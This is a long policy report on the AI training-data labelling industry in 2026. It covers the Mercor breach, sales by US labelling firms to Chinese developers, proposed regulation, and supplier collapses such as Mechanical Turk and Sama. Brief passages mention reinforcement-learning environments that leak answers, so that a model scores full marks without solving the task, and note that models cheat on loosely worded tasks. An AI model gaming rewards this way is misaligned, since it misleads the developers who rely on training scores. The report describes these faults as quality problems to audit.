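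LiteLLM had obtained its certifications through Delve, a start-up that automates much of the paperwork. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve of giving customers ready-made evidence and nearly identical audit reports. Delve denied misleading anyone and said that independent auditors issued the reports. After the attack LiteLLM switched to Vanta, a competitor.

The evidence does not show that Delve was a cause of the breach, although some coverage treats it as one. A careful auditor might have noticed LiteLLM's long-lasting passwords. But an honest SOC 2 report would not necessarily have covered the version of one scanner, and nobody has shown that a false certificate led Mercor to install LiteLLM. Programmers usually choose free libraries because they work, without asking for a certificate. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, at least one of the lawsuits filed on 1 April names only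 Mercor, not Delve or the company behind LiteLLM.

A developer can learn more by asking a supplier specific questions, such as how long it keeps interview recordings and how quickly it can cancel every password. The developer can also hire people to attack the supplier's systems with permission. Frontier developers' own security also falls short of the highest level in a widely used standard from the research organisation RAND. That level is meant to withstand the most capable state hackers.

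### Security for cleared work

An attack like the one on Mercor would be much harder against a firm's secret work. Secret networks have no ordinary connection to the internet, so malware on one could not simply send passwords to a web address. Officials also have to approve software before it is installed, so a version released that morning would be very unlikely to reach the network.

Rules for sensitive but unclassified data are looser than those for classified data, but stricter than in commercial work. Defence contractors generally have to report a cyber incident affecting such data to the Pentagon within 72 hours. Since November 2025 the Pentagon has also been phasing in a certification scheme that requires many contractors to have an outside assessor check 110 security requirements. Contractors cannot choose which requirements to include, as companies preparing for SOC 2 can.

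Mercor's June update covers experts, customers and employees, and does not mention government data. Nearly all of Mercor's revenue comes from AI developers, so it probably held little government data. Scale has far more government work, but the documents Business Insider described came from commercial projects. Either firm could still have had unclassified government files on its ordinary systems, and an agency would have reasons not to announce the theft of such files.

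Even a labelling firm with excellent secure rooms keeps its payroll, email and recruitment files on an ordinary office network. Hackers who stole those files could identify the firm's cleared annotators, even if the secret images stayed safe. Governments have trouble protecting this kind of information too. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office.

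## August to December 2026: American labelling firms sell to Chinese AI developers

On 5 August 2026 Forbes reported that American labelling firms were selling training data to China's largest AI developers. Some of the firms also had US government contracts. Most such sales appear to be legal, and by the end of the year politicians, lawyers and the firms' competitors were arguing about whether they should be.

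### What Forbes found

According to Forbes, the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American labelling firms. *The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter article by Roko's Basilisk about the findings, traces the figure to two entrepreneurs in the industry, who relied on market estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It is therefore a second-hand estimate, not a total of known sales. Entrepreneurs have a reason to make the market sound large, and executives who want good service from suppliers may be willing to overstate their spending.

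American sales teams went to a machine-learning conference in Seoul that summer to meet their usual customers and found Chinese developers there looking to buy specific kinds of data. Tencent wanted data on finance, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves.

| Firm | Reported business with China | Reported work for US agencies |
|---|---|---|
| AfterQuery | At least $50 million in recurring revenue | – |
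| Mercor | About 2% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 | Told staff in July that it had won a federal contract |
| Surge AI | Chief executive travelled to China to meet developers | Small Army and Air Force contracts |
| Turing | Named as a supplier, with no amount | – |
| Scale AI | Turned down a ByteDance deal in 2024 | Pentagon agreement with a $500 million ceiling |

Mercor declined to comment to Forbes, while AfterQuery and Surge said they do not disclose their customers. None of the three denied the sales. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) says that all four firms reported to be selling to China later ignored questions from the New York Post.

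Scale said it refused ByteDance for national security reasons. It also had more government business to protect than its competitors, which continued to sell to Chinese developers.

### How much is $500 million?

Split equally, $500 million is about $83 million for each Chinese developer, a twelfth of Hovde's 2025 figure of roughly $1 billion for each leading American developer. The real gap is probably smaller, because the Chinese figure excludes data that developers buy at home or make themselves. The money is useful but not vital to the American industry. *Feeding the machine* gives a rough estimate of more than $10 billion for all spending on training data in 2025, mostly by about five companies. Chinese customers would account for less than 5% of that.

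The known sales, AfterQuery's $50 million and Mercor's Chinese revenue of probably about $28 million a year, make up only about 16% of the estimated $500 million. Surge is large enough to account for much of the rest, but neither Surge nor Turing has published its Chinese sales. The estimate covers every kind of labelling. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* points out that Forbes gave no separate amount for reinforcement-learning environments.

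Even a small budget can buy enough data to improve a model measurably. On 1 September Mercor published a guide to an experiment in which it trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists. On a separate test of 480 tasks, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned, the training tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million, excluding computing. An $83 million budget would buy more than 40,000 tasks even at the top price.

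Mercor ran this experiment to advertise its own product, and the test presumably resembled the training tasks, so the gain may not carry over to other work. The guide does not mention any sale to Alibaba. Qwen models are popular with researchers everywhere because anyone can download many of them.

### Mercor's Chinese customers

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, has since put the Chinese share of revenue at under 1%, compared with the 2% that Forbes reported. Both figures could be right if Mercor's total revenue grew while its Chinese sales stayed flat. Its second-quarter revenue was probably around $350 million, given its first-half total of $614 million and its rapid growth, so a 2% share would have been about $7 million. Sacra estimates that by the end of October Mercor was earning at a rate of $3 billion a year, or $750 million a quarter, of which $7 million would be 0.9%.

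The percentage could have halved without Mercor giving up any Chinese customers. Foody may also have been using a narrower definition, under which a contract with a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, for example, might count as Singaporean. A dollar figure, with a list of what it includes, would settle the matter.

Mercor has hired a manager to look after customers in Asia. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an office there in 2027, partly to win more business from Chinese developers.

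On 11 November ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, linked nine American suppliers to work for Chinese developers. The list added Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible to the four firms already in the news. ChinaTalk warned that the type of work and the strength of the evidence varied by firm, and that the list did not show that all nine had sold reinforcement-learning environments.

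The most specific finding came from data ChinaTalk reviewed, which indicated that Mercor had sold Alibaba environments for software engineering. Forbes had earlier described messages that suggested purchases involving Mercor and an Alibaba employee, but did not say what Alibaba bought. Two separate investigations therefore point to Alibaba as a Mercor customer. EconoTimes' account of them gives no price, so the size of the deal is unknown.

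In December, the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers, according to Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Foody denied that Mercor was helping Chinese companies copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. His critics would gain if American developers moved their orders away from Mercor, though they may well have been sincere.

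### What a Chinese buyer could get

A labelling firm can make new data for a Chinese developer, such as a set of finance tasks written to the developer's specification. Tencent's shopping list shows that Chinese developers want such data. AfterQuery's revenue shows that they buy a lot from labelling firms, but not what they buy. Custom data need not contain anything that an American developer paid for. The buyer mainly gains access to professionals whom the labelling firm has already found and tested.

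According to Roko's Basilisk, ready-made sets of tasks are the most profitable part of the business because a firm pays for the work once and sells it to several buyers. Forbes reported that ready-made data may save Chinese developers time testing different approaches to training. For example, if a developer spent $500,000 in computing and staff time on each of eight designs for a set of accounting tasks, a later buyer who received only the best design would avoid seven failed trials, saving $3.5 million.

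The reported sale to Alibaba is the best evidence that American environments have reached a Chinese developer. Analysts at the research company SemiAnalysis believe that Surge also sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these environments played a major part in improving the models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. The analysts follow the industry closely, but this is their opinion about private deals. No one outside the developers can tell how much of a model's progress came from one supplier.

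Know-how is much harder to trace. An accountant who has spent six months writing rubrics for OpenAI learns which criteria separate a good answer from a merely plausible one, and how models cheat on loosely worded tasks. A confidentiality agreement cannot easily stop the accountant from using that knowledge for the next customer. The same applies to the engineers who build environments and the managers who check them. Roko's Basilisk argues that firms develop their methods on custom projects for OpenAI or Anthropic and then use them to make standard packages for everyone. This very likely happens to some extent, but there is no published example of a technique moving from an American developer to a Chinese one in this way.

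A more serious allegation is that a labelling firm passed on data belonging to an American customer. No public evidence supports the allegation, and the firms have a strong incentive not to share such data. If OpenAI found that a competitor had its private rubrics, it could sue the supplier and cancel every order. Mercor would be risking customers who provide nearly all its revenue to please others who provide a percent or two. An employee might leak the files for a bribe, but could do so even if the firm had no Chinese customers.

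The kind of task also matters. ChinaTalk said that environments for cybersecurity or biology might help a model do dangerous work, but did not establish that any of the reported sales covered those subjects. It also cautioned that training on ordinary coding does not by itself make a model a capable hacker. Tencent's request for cybersecurity data shows an interest in the subject, but a bank's security team would want much the same data.

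### McCaul's demand

Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to the Forbes report in an interview with the New York Post. He said a company that wants government contracts should not be "helping a Pentagon-designated Chinese military company build better AI".

*在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, presented this as an attempt to extend American restrictions from chips to data and skilled people. It also emphasised how little of the firms' revenue came from China. According to Christensen's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026), the sales drew more criticism in October, when a report by an organisation called CASE warned that they put national security and America's technological lead at risk.

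A demand made in an interview has no legal force. Congress would have to turn it into law, most likely through the annual defence bill, which often includes rules on whom the Pentagon may buy from. In early December lawmakers were considering stricter chip export controls for that bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

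McCaul's idea has a precedent. A 2023 defence law told the Pentagon to make certain consulting firms certify that they do not work for the Chinese government or for companies on several US blacklists, or else show that they have a plan for managing the conflict of interest. Congress could extend that requirement to labelling firms.

The effect would depend on how much each firm earns from each country's companies and agencies. 茄子 reports that Mercor's gross margin was 33% in the second quarter. At that margin, Chinese revenue of $28 million a year would leave about $9 million after expert pay and other direct costs. Mercor would give that up only for federal work that it expected to be worth more. Surge's military contracts were small, so if its Chinese business is large, it would probably drop the Army and keep Moonshot. The Pentagon would then have fewer suppliers, and Chinese developers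 would lose nothing.

McCaul's principle is better justified for secret work. A large Chinese customer of a firm that labels NGA's images would have reason to want to know what the agency is looking for, and would have some influence over the firm. But Scale and Enabled Intelligence, which have the largest contracts for that work, are not among the firms reported to be selling to China. McCaul's demand would mostly affect companies with little government business.

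If Congress applied the rule consistently, it would also reach well beyond labelling. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed in July that they supply AI to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both also work for the Pentagon. It would be odd to punish Surge for selling Tencent practice tasks while allowing OpenAI to sell it a finished model.

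### What existing rules cover

Since June 2026 the Pentagon has not been allowed to sign contracts with companies on its list of Chinese military companies, which has included Tencent since January 2025. Being listed damages a company's reputation and may frighten investors, but it does not stop American firms from selling rubrics to the company.

The Commerce Department's export controls apply to goods, software and technical information. Most of the strict rules cover items with a recognised military use or equipment for making advanced chips. A list of criteria for grading legal advice falls into neither category.

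One possible exception is Z.ai, which the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in January 2025 under its earlier name, Zhipu. Exporters generally need a licence to send a company on that list any American software that is not already public, even if it is harmless. Reinforcement-learning environments are at least partly software, so any American firm that sold them to Z.ai after that date might have needed a licence. That would depend on where the firm made the environments and how it delivered them. No authority has publicly accused Surge of breaking the rule.

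A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 limits transfers of certain data to China and five other countries. It covers sensitive personal data about large numbers of Americans, including their health records, finances, fingerprints and precise locations, as well as some data about government staff and sites. A labelling firm would violate the rule by sending a Chinese customer face scans of several thousand American experts, but it could send 50,000 medical rubrics that those experts had written, as long as the rubrics contained no real patients' records.

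The contrast with chips sharpened on 19 November, when a Commerce Department rule began requiring a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule mainly affects data centres outside China, which had let Chinese developers use American chips without importing them. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the developers as under pressure from both the chip restrictions and American AI companies, which were cracking down on practices the developers had long relied on.

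One of those practices is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. It is a cheap substitute for expert data, since a strong model can write thousands of worked solutions overnight. If American companies manage to stop it, Chinese developers will have to get more of their examples from people, and could therefore spend more with American labelling firms.

### A rule for training data

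*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) proposes closing the gap without waiting for Congress. The plan would use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict dealings with foreign countries during a declared emergency and is already the legal basis for the Justice Department's data rule. The president would issue an executive order, and the department would then write a similar rule for "covered AI development services". The rule would list the Chinese developers it applies to and the kinds of data it restricts, such as expert-written chains of reasoning and reinforcement-learning environments. Officials could update both lists as the industry changed.

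The main legal obstacle is the Berman Amendment, an exemption Congress passed in 1988 to stop presidents from using emergency powers to block trade in books, films and other "informational materials", which datasets closely resemble. Dagher would avoid the problem by restricting the service of making data to a customer's specification, but not anything available to the general public. The Justice Department justifies its existing rule in the same way. Dagher thinks this would also help the new rule survive a free-speech challenge.

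The drawback of this solution is that ready-made datasets, the products most likely to contain lessons from earlier American projects, are also the products most like published books. A firm could finish a set of tasks, offer it to any developer willing to pay, and argue that it had sold a finished work rather than a service. The government might answer that a dataset sold privately to six companies is not available to the general public. A court would have to decide, and until then the rule would be legally strongest against custom work and weakest against resold packages.

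Dagher argues fairly persuasively that officials could enforce the rule. A labelling firm has a handful of large customers and knows who they are, whereas a chatbot company has millions of users to check. The industry also employs tens of thousands of contractors, any of whom might report an illegal project. Under US law, people who report violations of IEEPA already receive between 10% and 30% of the penalty, paid from a $300 million fund. The maximum civil penalty can be twice the value of the deal. If a $10 million sale drew that penalty, a contractor who exposed it could collect between $2 million and $6 million.

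However, the contractors often don't know who the client is, so an expert writing tax rubrics might not know that the rubrics were going to Shenzhen. The most likely informants are managers and sales staff, who are much fewer in number. A buyer could also set up a company in a third country to place the order, or get a copy of the files from someone who bought them legally. Smugglers still get chips into China even though chips are bulky and carry serial numbers, and a dataset is easier to smuggle because it can be copied in minutes.

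Dagher accepts that some data would get through but argues that raising China's costs is enough. Whether higher costs are enough depends on how quickly Chinese developers could get similar data elsewhere.

### China's own labelling industry

China has had a large labelling industry since the late 2010s, built on cheap labour. Li, in an article for Harvard Kennedy School, writes that the industry emerged between 2017 and 2019 and peaked in 2025, and describes long hours and unclear pay. Many of its workers sit in "data-labeling centers" in inland valleys. According to Sixth Tone, these centres have rows of workstations with timers and correction slips, and are in communities that the government built to rehouse people during its campaigns against poverty. They can do simple tasks such as drawing boxes around cars very cheaply, but are of little help to a developer that needs specialists such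 as heart surgeons.

A newer group of companies is trying to supply the expert data. The best known, UniPat, was reportedly discussing an investment of about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion in September 2026, when it was less than a year old. Its founder, Li Kuan, had worked on training and training data for Alibaba's Qwen models. 硅星人 reports that competitors such as Humanlaya and Copula Lab were also attracting investors, some at valuations close to $2 billion. It also reports that the boom reached China about six months after Silicon Valley.

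These companies' data is not obviously cheap. People in the industry told 硅星人 that a record of someone using a piece of software sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440). A record that captures every step of office work can cost about 10,000 yuan (nearly $1,500). That is in the same range as the price of American environment tasks, though a recording is a different product from a task that a model can attempt. The prices have tempted companies that never meant to sell data. The founder of a profitable app asked a friend at DeepSeek where models were heading, and the friend suggested giving up the product and selling the data.

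Quality is a bigger problem than price. Chinese researchers often find local data so poor that they would rather build environments themselves, which takes time away from other research. 硅星人 relays reports of experts lending their names to machine-written data, and of suppliers offering shares in their companies to win orders.

*RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) calls the environments that Chinese suppliers sell to the country's leading developers unreliable. It cites a set released publicly by the electronics company Xiaomi, in which two thirds of the environments leaked the answer in the log of code changes, so a model could score full marks without solving the problem. CMLKevin and Sun have a reason to stress such faults, because they are seeking support for a project to audit these environments. Xiaomi may also have built this set itself rather than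 bought it from a supplier. American suppliers make similar mistakes, but a developer that can buy from both countries can at least compare their environments.

UniPat's expected investors could limit its appeal in China. Alibaba was reportedly leading the investment, with Tencent taking part. Both develop their own models, so a Chinese competitor might worry about sharing its plans with UniPat, as Google worried about Scale when Meta bought a stake in it. That competitor might see an American supplier with no Chinese owner as safer, but a US ban would remove this advantage.

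The Chinese government is helping. Forward Future reports that the National Data Administration published a plan in June 2026 for high-quality datasets in more than two dozen fields, and describes it as part of an effort to make China a major supplier of training data to the world. But regulators have reportedly also discussed limiting the training data that leaves China, as part of proposals to restrict foreign access to the country's best models. The plan and the limits would be compatible if officials shared the datasets that spread Chinese influence and withheld those that give Chinese developers an advantage.

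China already has plenty of doctors, engineers and accountants, whom money and official support alone could not produce. Its young companies mainly lack practice in turning these experts' knowledge into tasks that a model can learn from. American firms acquired that practice in two or three years.

### What a ban would cost and achieve

The American industry could afford to lose its Chinese customers. Mercor's annualised revenue rose by an estimated $1 billion between June and October 2026, twice what all six Chinese developers are said to spend with American firms in a year. Roko's Basilisk argues that firms will not voluntarily stop selling because part of their business depends on Chinese purchases of ready-made data. This is implausible for Mercor if those purchases are only 2% of its revenue, even at a high profit margin. It may be true of AfterQuery, which is much smaller.

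A ban on sales to Chinese developers might hurt smaller American developers more than the suppliers. Sean Cai, a consultant on training data, told Forbes that a ban would damage open-source AI in the United States, because only the two or three richest developers could afford to build their own networks of experts. His argument presumably depends on buyers sharing the cost of each dataset. If a dataset costs $2 million to make, eight buyers can cover it at $250,000 each. Without four Chinese buyers, the other four would have to pay $500,000 each, and a university or a small company might drop out. But Chinese customers provide so little of the industry's revenue that prices for most products would probably rise much less than this.

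If the United States restricted these sales, some of the Chinese orders would go to firms in other countries. The Information reports that Appen, an Australian firm, has increasingly turned to Chinese developers for business. Many of the experts who work for American firms live abroad, and a company in Singapore or India could hire them. To prevent this, the United States would need its allies to adopt similar rules, as it did with chipmaking machines. Those negotiations took years, even though only a few companies make the machines.

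A ban would hurt Chinese developers most in subjects where American practice matters, such as US law and accounting, and where suppliers have learned through long projects with the leading developers. It would hurt them less in coding, where a computer can check most answers and China has many programmers. It would also push them to buy from UniPat and its competitors, which would learn from filling the orders. A few years later, American suppliers could be competing with those companies elsewhere.

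Restricting access to chips is a better-tested way to slow a developer down. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all use of American chips abroad. There is no similar estimate for losing American training data. Chips and training data are also each less useful without the other. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times, so one pass through 2,000 tasks with 64 attempts each takes 128,000 attempts. A developer short of chips cannot make full use of all the tasks it buys, but it will especially want good ones because it has less computing to waste on bad ones.

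The proposals also depend on what the US government wants from China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology and enforcing controls strictly, and considers something in between more likely. The government is unlikely to start a new dispute over rubrics if it is prepared to trade away parts of its chip controls, but strict enforcement would make it harder to explain why companies such as Tencent can still buy American expertise by the task.

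## Autumn 2026: Suppliers close, and governments weigh ways to depend on them less

While American labelling firms defended their sales to China in the autumn of 2026, other suppliers were closing or shrinking. Amazon shut its marketplace for small tasks in September. Sama was liquidating by November, and Scale AI cut part of its frontier data team in December. None of these events is known to have stopped a large AI programme, but some customers and workers had only weeks to prepare.

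### Amazon closes Mechanical Turk

In 2005 Amazon launched Mechanical Turk, a website where customers paid people a few cents to do small tasks that computers could not, such as judging the mood of a sentence. In 2018 it began promoting the site as a source of labels for machine learning. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also ran SageMaker Ground Truth, a labelling service whose customers could send data to Mechanical Turk workers, an outside firm or their own staff, according to AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*.

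On 30 July 2026 Amazon stopped accepting new customers for both services and for Augmented AI, which lets people check a model's answers, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk*. *Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support* (Wheatley, 2026) quoted Amazon's assurance that existing users "will not be impacted by this change". Less than four weeks after the change took effect, news broke that Mechanical Turk would close completely on 30 September. Only a fraction of users saw a notice on the site, and many workers learned of the closure from one another in online forums, according to Tech Policy Press' *Mechanical Turk Is Closing*.

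The closure notice covered only Mechanical Turk. AWS told existing Ground Truth customers that they could keep using the service as normal, though it planned no new features. Mechanical Turk's customers had received much the same promise, so a careful Ground Truth customer would make sure its labels and instructions also worked elsewhere.

Amazon gave no reason for the closure beyond an "assessment" of its services, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. Language models are a likely cause, since customers who could ask a model directly had little reason to pay a worker who might use one anyway. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich found that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than Mechanical Turk workers at labelling tweets and news articles, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. Another team estimated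 that year that between 33% and 46% of workers on one summarising task were using a language model.

Small companies and academic researchers probably lost the most. Frontier developers already bought most of their data from specialised firms, and NGA could never have put secret images on an open website.

### Sama loses Meta and then liquidates

Sama began labelling data for Meta in 2017. It also took on content moderation, deciding whether posts break a platform's rules, but stopped moderating in 2023 and kept the labelling. In early 2026 its workers said they had seen private footage from Meta's smart glasses, including people having sex. Their accounts led to privacy investigations in Britain and Kenya and a class action in the United States, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired*.

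Meta then ended its work with Sama, saying that the company did not meet its standards. A Kenyan workers' organisation alleged that the real reason was that workers had spoken out. On 16 April Sama sent redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi (Vota, 2026, *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*).

By November Sama was selling off its assets, citing lawsuits, according to a letter to its creditors reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). The lawsuits were a threat to the company. In 2024 some 185 former moderators were seeking $1.6 billion from Meta and Sama, or more than $8 million each, according to AP. In April 2026 a Kenyan court ruled in favour of 187 former moderators, according to *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* (Ground News, 2026). Another 30 have sued for 3.6 billion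 shillings, or about $28 million, according to *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni).

But Sama had survived in court since 2022, and it collapsed seven months after losing Meta's work, so the lost income probably mattered at least as much as the lawsuits. Losing that income also made a long court case harder to afford, while the large legal claims made it harder to find new customers and investors.

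Most of the claims came from content moderation, which Sama had given up three years earlier. Sama's collapse still affected customers who had only ever bought labelled images. A buyer that inspected only the team on its own project would have missed the danger.

Vota criticises the Rockefeller Foundation and the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank, for supporting this kind of outsourcing as a way to reduce poverty without considering what would happen if a large client left. An AI developer that relies on such a firm has the same reason to ask how much of the firm's income comes from its largest client.

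### Scale AI cuts its frontier data team

Scale's December cuts were much smaller. The company did not give a number, but a person familiar with the cuts said it had dismissed dozens of people. A spokesperson said that Scale was still investing in the business and was reorganising the team to suit AI developers and corporate customers, according to Faisal. Scale has divided its generative AI and data unit into five specialised areas.

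Scale had about 1,300 full-time employees in mid-2026, close to the number left after the July 2025 layoffs, so it seems to have moved jobs into other work more than it has shrunk. Its recent customers include the Mayo Clinic and the law firm Simpson Thacher. In *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, Dina (2026) interpreted the choice of a cloud executive as a sign of the same move towards business customers.

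This could benefit government customers in the short term, because their work is now a larger part of Scale's plans. The effect over several years is less certain, because Scale learned how to train and test language models partly by working for the leading developers, and a smaller frontier team would give it fewer chances to learn their latest methods.

### How harm to workers interrupts supply

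A pay dispute can stop work within days. Njanja (2023) reports in *Meta's content moderation partner, Sama, is compelled to pay moderators* that moderators picketed Sama's Nairobi headquarters in 2023 because they had not received their April salaries, and that a court then ordered the company to pay them. A software fault can also stop work. Computer Weekly's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation* reported that a suspected payments fault locked hundreds of people out of Mechanical Turk in May 2024. The lockout cut off the workers' income and their customers' access to them.

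In the United States, contractors have sued Scale and Surge, arguing that the firms should have treated them as employees. An annotator might earn $20 an hour for 30 paid hours a week and spend another six unpaid hours reading instructions. If a court decides that the annotator is an employee, the firm has to pay for all 36 hours, plus payroll tax of 7.65%, which raises the weekly cost by 29%, from $600 to $775. Back pay for 10,000 such workers over a 50-week year would come to $60 million. Surge could probably afford that, but a small firm might close.

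Disturbing material can make a firm give up a contract. OpenAI hired Sama to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for a system that would filter them out of ChatGPT. Sama dropped the work in early 2022, months before the contracts were due to end. Vota writes that most of the roughly three dozen workers moved to lower-paid projects and others lost their jobs. OpenAI needed only a few dozen people and could find another supplier, but that firm's staff would have to read the same material.

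Firms also leave whole countries at short notice. In March 2024 workers in Kenya learned by email that Remotasks, Scale's task website, was ending its operations there. A customer that needs Swahili speakers then has to find them through another firm, and the new firm may not know which of them did good work.

Court rulings have made Kenya riskier for the large companies that buy this labour. In June 2023 a judge decided that Facebook, not Sama, was the moderators' "true employer", according to *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) by Foxglove, which supports the workers' case. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed the moderators to continue suing Meta in Kenya, according to the legal blog Conflict of Laws. A company cannot rely on an outsourcing contract to keep it out of court there, which gives it a reason to treat workers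 better but also to leave.

Kenyan politicians have tried to keep the companies in the country. BHRRC's *Tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights* describes a petition against one bill by 35 technology workers. They wrote that the president had promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits, and that a parliamentary leader had confirmed that technology companies had threatened to withdraw their investments. The Oversight Lab, a human rights group that supports the petition, wants stricter rules for outsourcing firms and compensation for affected workers, Techweez's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026) reports.

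Protection from lawsuits would remove one cause of Sama's collapse, but workers would still have reasons to strike, resign or talk to journalists. Meta's departure followed workers' accounts of the smart-glasses footage. Better pay would cost the buyers little. Annotators at Sama's delivery centre earned about $301 a month in a study that Vota describes. A 10% rise for 1,000 of them would cost about $360,000 a year, a tiny part of what a leading developer spends on labelling.

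The same study, which randomly assigned 1,115 young applicants in Nairobi to different groups, gives good evidence that the jobs helped people. Those who received training and a job referral to Sama earned 37% more per month than the comparison group, while training alone produced no gain after two and a half years. The workers therefore had a lot to lose when a client left. The study did not cover what happens when more than a thousand people with similar skills look for work in the same city at once.

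Buyers can look for early signs of trouble. Fairwork, a research project based at Oxford University that scores employers, gave Sama 5 out of 10 in 2023 and 3 in 2025, even though it counted 22 changes or new commitments by the company. Buyers cannot tell from a low score when a firm will fail, but it is a good reason to ask about unpaid wages, lawsuits and staff turnover.

### Labels made by models

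AI models now do much of the routine labelling work. For SAM 3, an image model that Meta released in November 2025, some AI models proposed outlines of objects and others checked them, while people concentrated on the cases the models handled badly. Meta reported that this more than doubled output compared with people working alone. xAI made a similar change in September 2025, when it dismissed about 500 of its 1,500 in-house annotators, mostly generalists, and said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold.

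Usually, a model labels everything and people check only the labels with low confidence scores. If 90,000 of 100,000 labels have high scores, people check only the other 10,000, and the buyer saves most of the cost. But if 1% of the high-confidence labels are wrong, nobody catches those 900 errors. If 100 of the images show a new missile launcher that wasn't in the model's training data, the model might label all of them as trucks with high confidence, and they would be among the 900 errors.

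People can find such errors by also checking a sample of the high-confidence labels, with extra checks on images from new places or sensors. These checkers need to know what the launcher looks like, and on a military programme they may need a security clearance to find out. NGA also needs its analysts to settle disputed cases and to label the test images used to measure the accuracy of the automatic labels. Even in the Zurich study, the researchers measured ChatGPT's accuracy against labels written by trained assistants.

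Automatic labelling can replace dependence on one firm with dependence on another. An agency that labels its images with a commercial model needs permission to run it on a secret network, and has to test the labels again whenever the developer changes the model. The agency may need fewer annotators, but it could face serious problems if the developer stopped supplying the model.

### Tasks that a computer can score

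A computer can check the answer to a maths problem or run a program to see whether it works. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used such checks to train a model called R1-Zero without first showing it any human demonstrations. During training, its score on problems from an American maths competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek published the result in January 2025, and this kind of training has since become standard.

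Someone still has to supply the problems and write the checks for the answers. DeepSeek also added thousands of worked examples, some of them edited by people, to make the answers of its main model, R1, readable. Before training starts, a person, or a model that people have tested, also has to look for faults such as the leaked answers in Xiaomi's environments.

Scoring is harder when experts disagree or results take years to appear. A computer can confirm that a contract contains a termination clause, but a lawyer has to decide whether the clause protects the client.

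Spending, the best current evidence, suggests that automation is not ending developers' dependence on experts. Mercor's estimated annualised revenue roughly quadrupled in the first ten months of 2026, while models improved enormously. If developers could do without experts, Mercor should have been shrinking. Its revenue could still fall suddenly, since a developer that found a good substitute could cancel its orders within weeks.

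Automation has so far replaced some kinds of worker much faster than it has replaced suppliers. It removes the workers who are easiest to replace, such as those who labelled sentences on Mechanical Turk. The remaining work goes to specialists and analysts with security clearances, who are scarcer, so a firm that already employs them can be harder to replace than one whose workers drew boxes around cars in images.

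### Comparing the remedies

Governments have several ways to reduce their dependence on a labelling firm, and each protects against different problems. The table compares five.

| Remedy | If the supplier closes | If someone steals its files | If its labels are corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second supplier | Some work continues | Adds another target | The firms can check each other |
| Government-owned labels and class lists | Finished work is safe | No protection | Easier to trace and repair |
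| In-house annotators | Work continues | Fewer outsiders hold secrets | Staff could still be at fault |
| A right to take over the work | Can keep the team together | No protection | No protection |
| Ownership and customer checks | Little protection | Helps against owners and customers, not hackers | Helps against a hostile owner |

No remedy in the table replaces the integrity checks that catch corrupted labels, such as a secret test set.

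### Paying for a second supplier

Suppose a secret programme relies on one firm for all 100 of its cleared annotators, and the firm suddenly closes. The agency takes two months to sign an emergency contract with a replacement. The replacement already has secure rooms and approved software, but its new recruits need eight months to get clearances and then one month of training. The programme gets no labels for 11 months and loses 1,100 annotator-months of work.

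Now suppose a second firm had been doing 20% of the orders, with 20 annotators. When the main firm closes, the second firm already has a contract, so it can start recruiting the other 80 at once and have them ready after nine months. Until then the programme still gets a fifth of its labels, so it loses 80 × 9 = 720 annotator-months.

| | One supplier | Second firm on 20% of orders |
|---|---|---|
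| Output just after the failure | None | 20% |
| Full output returns after | 11 months | 9 months |
| Work lost if all recruits need clearances | 1,100 annotator-months | 720 annotator-months |
| Work lost if half the old staff can transfer | 700 annotator-months | 400 annotator-months |

The last row assumes that half of the failed firm's annotators join the replacement and need only the month of training. Hiring them saves more work than having the second firm does, because clearances cause most of the delay. A second firm is therefore most useful if it can recruit people who already have clearances or quickly move cleared staff from its other government contracts.

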